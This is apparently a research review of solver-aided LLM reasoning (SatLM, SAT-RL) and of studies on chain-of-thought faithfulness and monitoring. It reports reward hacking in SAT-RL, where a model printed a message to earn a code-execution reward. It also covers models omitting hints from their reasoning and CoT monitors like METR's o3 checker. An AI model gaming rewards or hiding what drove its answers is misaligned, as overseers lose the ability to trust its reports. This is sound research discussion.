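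In one of their prompt examples, Jeff buys 6 pairs of shoes and 4 jerseys for $560, a jersey costs a quarter as much as a pair of shoes, and the problem is to find the total cost of the shoes. To write a program, the model must work out that one pair costs 560 / (6 + 4 × 1/4), so it has to solve the equations itself. With SatLM, it only writes down the equations stated in the question, 6s + 4j = 560 and j = s/4, and specifies 6s as the value to find. A solver finds that s is 80 and j is 20, so the shoes cost $480.

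The solver is Z3, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical or arithmetic constraints. For example, if the constraints are x + y = 3 and x − y = 1, adding the equations gives 2x = 4, so x = 2 and y = 1. If the query is x − 2, the answer is 0.

Two kinds of bad translation can stop the solver from answering:

- **Contradictory constraints:** If x = y + 1 and y = x + 1, then x = x + 2, which is impossible.
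- **Ambiguous constraints:** If x = y + 1 and x > 0, then x could be 1 with y = 0, or 2 with y = 1, and so on. A query about x has no single answer.

The formal condition for an answer a is ∀V (Φ ⇒ Q = a), where Φ is the set of constraints, V is the set of variables in Φ, and Q is the query. This means that every assignment of values that satisfies the constraints must give the answer a.

These are the main results with code-davinci-002, taking the model's single most likely output:

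| Dataset | Chain of thought | Program-aided | SatLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-SYS (maths with systems of equations) | 46.5% | 43.4% | 69.4% |
| GSM | 62.7% | 72.7% | 71.8% |
| ALGEBRA (textbook problems) | 53.6% | 52.3% | 77.5% |
| LSAT (law school admission puzzles) | 23.5% | – | 35.0% |
| CLUTRR (family relations) | 40.8% | 58.9% | 68.3% |
| ProofWriter (five-step proofs) | 80.1% | 83.7% | 99.7% |

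On GSM-SYS, SatLM beat programs by 26 points. The paper's abstract gives this gain as 23%, which instead matches SatLM's lead over chain of thought. The dataset favours a solver because the researchers built it from 547 GSM questions whose written solutions seemed to use systems of equations. On ordinary GSM, SatLM was slightly behind programs. Many of those questions list the steps in the order needed to calculate the answer, which leaves little planning for a solver to do. When the researchers sampled 40 outputs and took the most common answer, SatLM moved ahead on GSM too, by 84.8% to 82.4%.

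To see how much of the gain came from the solver, Ye and colleagues had the model write the same constraints and then solve them itself, step by step. Accuracy on GSM-SYS was 54.5%, so writing the constraints first raised accuracy by 8 points over ordinary chain of thought, and the solver added another 15. A later method, *Non-Interactive Symbolic-Aided Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning* (2025), also puts symbolic notation into the model's reasoning and uses no solver.

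The researchers also read the model's answers to 40 GSM-SYS problems that the solver got right and the model got wrong. In 72.5% of them the model had planned badly, and in the rest it had miscalculated. In a similar case from GSM, three people's ages add up to 100. The constraints reduce to 4j + 20 = 100, where j is John's age, but the model dropped one j and wrote 3j + 20. It therefore calculated John's age as 26.67 instead of 20 and gave the wrong answer for Peter's age, which the question asked for.

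### What the solver guarantees

A solver that finds no answer is useful in itself, because the system can then decline to answer. Unlike Ye's earlier calibrators, this needs no labelled examples. These are the outcomes on GSM-SYS:

| Outcome | Program-aided | SatLM |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 43.3% | 69.4% |
| Wrong answer | 52.5% | 20.6% |
| Error or time-out | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Contradictory constraints | – | 2.4% |
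| Ambiguous constraints | – | 5.0% |

SatLM answered 90.0% of the questions and got 69.4% of the full set right, so its accuracy on the questions it answered was 77.1%. Programs answered 95.8% and were right on 45.2% of those. Most of that difference comes from SatLM's better answers, and the rest comes from abstaining. The solver caught errors in about a third of the questions SatLM didn't get right, so SatLM abstained on those and answered the other two thirds incorrectly.

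The solver catches only errors that leave the constraints in conflict or incomplete. In one GSM question, a dog is 30 inches long, its tail is half as long as its body, and its head is a sixth as long as its body. The model left out the body and made the tail and head fractions of the dog's full length. This gave 15 and 5 inches, which do not add up to 30, so the solver reported a contradiction. In another question, the model left out the constraint that three numbers add up to 500, so the solver found many possible answers.

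Other misreadings produce consistent constraints. In one problem, Jonathan needs 2 more toys to have five times as many as James, who has 80. Jonathan therefore has 398, but the model's constraints gave 400, which is also a plausible answer. SatLM guarantees that its answer follows from the constraints, but it can't guarantee that the constraints match the question.

That is still more than a written explanation offers, because SatLM's answer actually comes from the constraints. They are a faithful account of the last part of the process, and a reader can check the answer just by comparing them with the question. But they don't show why the model wrote them, and Ye and colleagues point out that the model also reasons while it translates. In one problem it had to work out that "animals" meant the chickens and the cows together, and no constraint records how it did so.

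The solver can be slow on nonlinear arithmetic or on statements about all objects of some kind, and some problems are hard to express in its logic. SatLM also makes only one attempt. The researchers suggested returning the solver's feedback to the model so that it could repair the constraints, but left this to future work.

### Do newer models still need a solver?

Much of the maths in these tests has since become easy for language models. In *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, He and Wang (2025) report that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 94.6% on GSM with chain of thought alone, but 87.7% when it wrote Python code for a solver without an example to follow. Accuracy fell much further on EntailmentBank, from 81.8% to 27.4%. That test asks whether a conclusion follows from facts in everyday language, and the drop was largely because the translations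 left out things that the text took for granted.

Zebra puzzles gave the opposite result. Their clues determine who lives in which house, with which pet and so on. GPT-4o solved 28.2% of them with chain of thought and 71.7% with a solver and one worked example. On the hard puzzles, the figures were 8.9% and 62.1%. He and Wang conclude that a solver helps when there are many possibilities to search and little is left unstated. This fits SatLM's big gains on systems of equations and lack of gains on ordinary GSM.

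GPT-4o lacked the training in long reasoning that later models received. Sun and Meel (2026) provide more recent evidence in *SAT-RL*. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, to teach the open model Qwen3.5-9B to call solvers. In their main test, SAT-Bench, the model must decide whether all the conditions in a puzzle can hold at once.

| Model | SAT-Bench | Enigmata |
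|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained to use solvers | 97.2% | 59.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained with general tools | 83.5% | 47.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 92.0% | 70.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.0% | 72.5% |

Training with solvers helped the small model, which beat two much larger commercial ones on the type of puzzle it had practised. It remained well behind them on Enigmata, a collection of 36 other kinds of puzzle. On competition maths, where Qwen3.5-9B already scored 86.7%, the training added only 1.6 points. So a solver can still help a model that reasons well, but mainly on problems with many interacting constraints. Sun and Meel seem to have tested the commercial models without a solver, so it is unclear how much one would help them.

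Their training also exposed a problem that SatLM did not have. They rewarded the model for correct answers and also for writing a formula logically equivalent to the true one. Without the second reward, accuracy was 91.2%, but only 80.6% of the formulas were equivalent to the true ones, so at least a tenth of the answers must have been right despite a wrong formula. Some of the model's programs only loaded Z3 and printed a message saying so, which was enough to earn the reward for running code without errors. In SatLM the answer has to come from the solver, but a model that can write its own answer after calling a solver can ignore the solver's result, and its formula may then be as unfaithful as any written explanation.

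With the reward for correct formulas, 94.0% of the formulas were equivalent to the true ones. But that reward requires a true formula to compare against, which ordinary questions don't have. SAT-Bench has them because its makers started from formulas and turned them into stories. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, note that anyone who uses a solver still has to check that the translation captures the intended meaning.

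A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of a formal proof, so nobody has to trust the solver or model that produced it. Such proofs can be hard to produce. In *LLM2SMT*, Janota and Olšák (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write an entire solver without any human-written code. According to the summary in *Visored* (2026), generating proofs was the hardest part. The model needed a lot of human guidance to make the solver produce Lean proofs, and these still failed on some problems. A checked proof also establishes only the formal statement, which may misstate the original problem. If the model had misread Jonathan's toys in the same way, Lean would have accepted a proof that he has 400.

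## Later tests of what written reasoning shows, 2023 to 2026

Most people who use a language model read the reasoning it writes rather than connecting the model to a solver. Since 2022, researchers have learned more about when that reasoning improves answers, whether it shows how the model reached them, and whether it can indicate that an answer is wrong.

### Where reasoning improves accuracy

In 2022, Ye and Durrett suspected that explanations help more on program-like tasks than on questions about a text. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024), which Ye and Durrett co-wrote, tested this on a much larger scale. It cites SatLM and uses SatLM's prompts, but it doesn't cite the 2022 paper.

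The researchers first searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain of thought with answering directly, in 1,218 separate comparisons. Chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words), 12.3 on maths and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with chain of thought and 56.1 without it.

Their own tests, with 14 models and 20 datasets, showed the same pattern. Chain of thought added as much as 66.9 points on GSM but almost nothing on questions about common sense or reading comprehension. The dataset closest to the 2022 study is MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts, like those in HotpotQA. Chain of thought brought no overall improvement on MuSiQue.

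Outside maths and formal logic, 59 of the 182 combinations of model and dataset still showed a statistically significant gain from chain of thought. But 26 of those were on MMLU and MMLU Pro, two collections of exam questions that include a lot of maths. As much as 95% of the gain on MMLU came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. The results on StrategyQA, where 10 models improved, and MuSR, where six did, are more interesting. MuSR is a set of long puzzles, including murder mysteries, that Ye helped create. Both datasets were designed to need several steps, so they are favourable cases for chain of thought.

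To find out why chain of thought helps with maths, Sprague and colleagues had models write a plan for each problem as a Python program or a set of logical statements. The models then answered immediately, worked through the plan step by step, or passed it to a tool that ran it. For many models and datasets, the plan alone accounted for little of the gain. Working through it helped much more, and using the tool helped even more in most settings. They call chain of thought "a poor (but universal) approximation" to a solver.

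### Training models to think before they reply

All of these findings concern models that wrote out their reasoning because a prompt asked for it. Developers now train models to reason at length, mostly on maths and code, where a program can check answers and reward correct ones. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, found that this skill doesn't carry over well to requests such as outlining an essay. Open models trained on maths scored below ordinary models on WildBench, a test made from real user requests.

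Their alternative has the model write its reasoning z and then its reply y to a request x. A second model, trained on human preferences, scores the reply, and training maximises the expected score r(y, x). They also trained a matching version of every model without the reasoning. These are the scores without and with it, for versions that had first practised on sample replies:

| Starting model | Chat (three tests) | Creative writing | PopQA (rare facts) | MMLU-Redux |
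|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.1 → 35.4 | 84.2 → 80.9 | 24.5 → 30.3 | 61.2 → 61.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 35.8 → 44.0 | 83.6 → 84.3 | 31.8 → 34.0 | 71.7 → 70.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0 → 34.7 | 60.9 → 65.7 | 24.4 → 22.8 | 72.8 → 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 31.8 → 39.2 | 72.6 → 75.6 | 21.9 → 22.5 | 73.1 → 71.5 |

The consistent chat gains qualify the earlier finding, since they show that reasoning can help outside maths if a model has been trained for it. Prompting alone didn't help. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B's chat average was −28.7 with a prompt that asked for reasoning and −28.4 without one (WildBench scores can be negative).

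But the chat scores measure which replies model judges rate highly. They are little evidence about textual questions with a definite answer, the subject of the 2022 paper. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of exam questions, three of the four models in the table got worse, although the paper's abstract reports gains of one to three points on general knowledge. The models that reason also use more computation per reply, and Sprague and colleagues had argued that a fair comparison should equalise computation.

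Results on other textual tasks are also mixed. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compares reasoning and ordinary models from the same series on questions about what other people know or believe. The reasoning models did better on one test, worse in every pairing on another, and worse in most comparisons on a third.

This training also gives little reason to trust the reasoning as an explanation. The models in the table first learned the format from 6,000 examples written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini's actual reasoning is hidden, so the researchers had Gemini write a simulated version. The later reward depends only on the reply, so a model isn't penalized if its reasoning has little to do with that reply.

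Ye's other recent work is mostly about making models reason better. A 2024 paper on getting models to ground their answers in sources and cite them is the closest to his 2022 concerns. The 2025 papers on his homepage cover long documents, combining reasoning skills and learning from several attempts at the same question. The homepage lists nothing from 2026, but it is out of date. His University of Alberta profile lists his current interests as open-ended reasoning, more efficient reinforcement learning and coding agents.

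### From factuality to faithfulness

After 2022, researchers turned to faithfulness, or whether an explanation reflects what caused the answer. Ye and Durrett hadn't tested this. It is hard to test because nobody knows the real cause of an answer in advance.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues avoided this problem by adding a known bias to the prompt. In one version, they reordered the options in the prompt's solved examples so that the right answer was always (A). When a model then wrongly chose (A) on a new question, they could check whether its explanation mentioned the pattern. Such biases lowered average accuracy across 13 tasks by as much as 36 percentage points. The explanations gave reasons for the wrong answers, often plausible ones, and did not mention the bias.

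This is the logic of Ye's 2021 test with altered inputs, but it also works for written explanations, because researchers only have to check whether the explanation mentions the bias. The forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes the design as keeping the reasoning roughly constant while the answer changes, so something other than the written reasoning must affect the answer. A model that mentions the bias has passed only one narrow test.

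In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to models trained to reason, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that an expert favours one option, or a grading program that reveals the answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning. According to the summary in Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so greater length did not indicate that a model had mentioned it. Further reinforcement learning on correct answers raised the rates only modestly before they levelled off.

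Young then ran the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and six types of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. The rate also varied by type of hint, and the lowest for any type was 35.5%. So the low figures from 2025 don't hold for reasoning models in general.

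These figures are also less exact than they look. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that appeal to someone's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more than they would by chance. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little, though the gap between 39.7% and 89.9% is too wide to be explained by the choice of method.

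A model's final answer usually reveals less about what influenced it than the model's thinking text does. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 answers that hints had changed, also from 12 open-weight models. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint only in its thinking text, and in 11.8% it did so in neither the thinking text nor the final answer. Young interprets a similar gap in his own data as systematic suppression. That seems too strong, since a final answer is normally a short summary that leaves out most of the thinking, including harmless parts. But someone who reads only the answer still faces the problem Ye and Durrett warned about.

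### Informative without being complete

How much this matters depends on what people use the reasoning for. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that use chain of thought also treat it as a way to interpret the model. The hint experiments are a good argument against doing so.

Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the experiments mistake incomplete accounts for unfaithful ones. A model's computation is spread over many parts of the network, so any short text about it must leave things out. When they applied other measures of faithfulness to reasoning that had failed the hint test, more than half of it counted as faithful for some models. They also found that models mention hints far more often when given more computation for reasoning.

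A more detailed reply is METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, noticed that the hints it copied from Anthropic were trivial. A model can use "the answer is (A)" without writing anything down, so there is little reason for the hint to appear in its reasoning. METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One is an email exchange about a donkey called Henry, who bites 3 inches off a piece of pasta and has 8 inches left. A colleague remarks that adding 4 to the original length gives the target answer, which is 15.

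The experiment went as follows:

1. Pick maths problems with whole-number answers that the model failed ten times out of ten. It can't guess these, so a right answer must come from the clue.
2. Measure how well the model can work out each clue without writing any reasoning.
3. Give it the problem with the clue, and keep clues that it reliably uses.
4. Have another model, OpenAI's o3, judge whether the reasoning either mentions the clue or shows every major step from the clue to the answer.

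METR ran this on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B. In 21,272 runs where the clue was too hard to use without written reasoning, it found only three that plausibly failed the test in step 4. Staff checked the runs that o3 had marked as failures but not the ones it had passed, so the true number may be higher, though it would have to be much higher to change the conclusion.

The standard in step 4 is loose, though. In METR's own example, a model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. This passes because the reasoning includes the whole calculation, even though the model made up where it came from. Under the stricter standard, which requires the model to mention using the clue, the models were unreliable even on hard clues. So the reasoning showed what the models calculated much more reliably than why they calculated it.

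For monitoring, the first may be enough. METR gave o3 the problem, the reasoning and the answer, without the clue, and asked whether the model had really solved the problem. o3 caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and cleared 96.2% of those that didn't. Even for clues that needed no reasoning, it caught about 99%. These rates are excellent, but they would produce many false alarms if clue use were rare. If 100 runs in 10,000 used a clue, o3 would catch about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 376 others. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to get the models to use clues consistently, and acknowledges that this may have made them mention the clues more often.

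Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give the theoretical reason why task difficulty matters. About 40 researchers signed the paper, many of them from leading AI companies. A transformer produces each word by passing information in one direction through a fixed number of layers. If a task needs more steps in sequence than those layers allow, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, using the text as working memory. On easier tasks a model may write out reasoning it doesn't need, so the text is much weaker evidence of how it reached its answer.

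The explanations Ye and Durrett collected with predict-then-explain in 2022 can't have served as memory for the answers, because the model wrote them after answering. Korbak and colleagues add that models without reasoning training are under the same pressure to look helpful in their explanations as in any other output. Reasoning models mostly avoid this pressure if developers reward only their final answers. But rewarding replies that people like, as Bhaskar and colleagues' method does, may still shape the reasoning indirectly, because the same weights produce the reasoning and the reply.

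Korbak and colleagues don't claim that the text contains all the relevant reasoning, or that it will stay readable under heavier training. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes to track both by having a language model rate how easy the text is to follow and how much of the reasoning needed for the answer it includes. Neither rating shows what caused the answer, and both are closer to Ye and Durrett's factuality and consistency.

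### Predicting errors from the reasoning

Ye and Durrett suggested in 2022 that a language model could replace their crude word-overlap score for checking explanations. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for a similar task. They showed it questions with the full responses of eight other or related models, roughly 10,000 responses per model, each marked right or wrong. Qwen3-8B then had to give the probability that a new response was right.

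On MMLU, it predicted which of Llama3-70B's answers were right better than that much larger model's own confidence did. Its accuracy was 2.4 points higher. Its AUROC, the chance that a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one, was 0.265 higher, a very large difference when guessing scores 0.5 and perfection 1. With the error rate held to 5%, a system using it could answer 30.0% more of the questions.

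Xiao and colleagues also tested the checker with only the question, with the question and the chosen option, and with the whole response. Each addition improved its predictions, and the wording of the response made a substantial difference. This supports the 2022 idea that an explanation contains information about whether the answer is right. However, the checker may be detecting hesitant wording rather than false statements.

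A checker may also just know the answer. When the researchers trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to judge each other's responses and their own, Qwen was better at judging both. The researchers attributed this to Qwen knowing more of the answers. When the models saw only the questions, they were about equally good at predicting which ones either model would get right, so neither had an advantage in judging itself. A checker is most valuable on questions it can't answer itself, and the MMLU results provide little evidence about those.

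Without such training, a model's check of its own work can be nearly useless. In one test in *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026), a model rated its confidence in its finished reasoning on 300 problems. The correlation between these ratings and being right was 0.019, where zero means no relation, and the correlation for a plain yes or no was −0.019.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, shown its own solutions in a separate session, found an illogical step in all 13 where people had confirmed one. The paper takes this as a sign that the strongest models are aware of such errors. But Claude also flagged 40 of the other 56 solutions, so only about a quarter of its warnings pointed to a confirmed case. Flagging so many solutions made it likely to catch most of the errors whether or not it recognized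 them.

Asking a reasoning model how sure it is doesn't solve the problem either. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) finds that stated confidence mainly predicts whether the model will commit to an answer or abstain. The probability these models assign to an answer is also a weaker guide, because their uncertainty is spread across all of their reasoning.

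A program can measure that uncertainty without understanding a word. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) defines confidence at each point in the text as

C = −(1/k) Σ log p

where the sum covers the k most likely next words (or parts of words) and p is the probability of each. If the top two have probabilities of 0.5 each, C is 0.69. If they have 0.99 and 0.01, C is 2.31, so a higher value means that the model strongly favours one continuation. Averaged over the reasoning, C tends to be higher when the answer is right, although an average can hide a short stretch where the model lost its way. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) therefore studies the whole curve of these values, with the question, the reasoning and the answer all withheld.

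This makes the reasoning useful as a warning even if its content is unfaithful. It also gives a standard for judging any method that reads the text, much as Ye and Durrett compared their calibrator with one that used only probabilities. However, many companies don't give users these probabilities, while anyone can pass a written explanation to a second model.

According to *Auditing the Judge* (2026), such judges are biased toward longer answers, answers in certain positions and their own writing. Its researchers compare a detector that reads a judge's internal signals with the probability the judge assigns to "yes" when asked if an answer is right, which they consider a strong baseline. They also point out that a detector trained on right and wrong answers may learn to track the judge's opinion instead of the truth, because the two usually agree. The detector would then fail on the answers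 the judge gets wrong.
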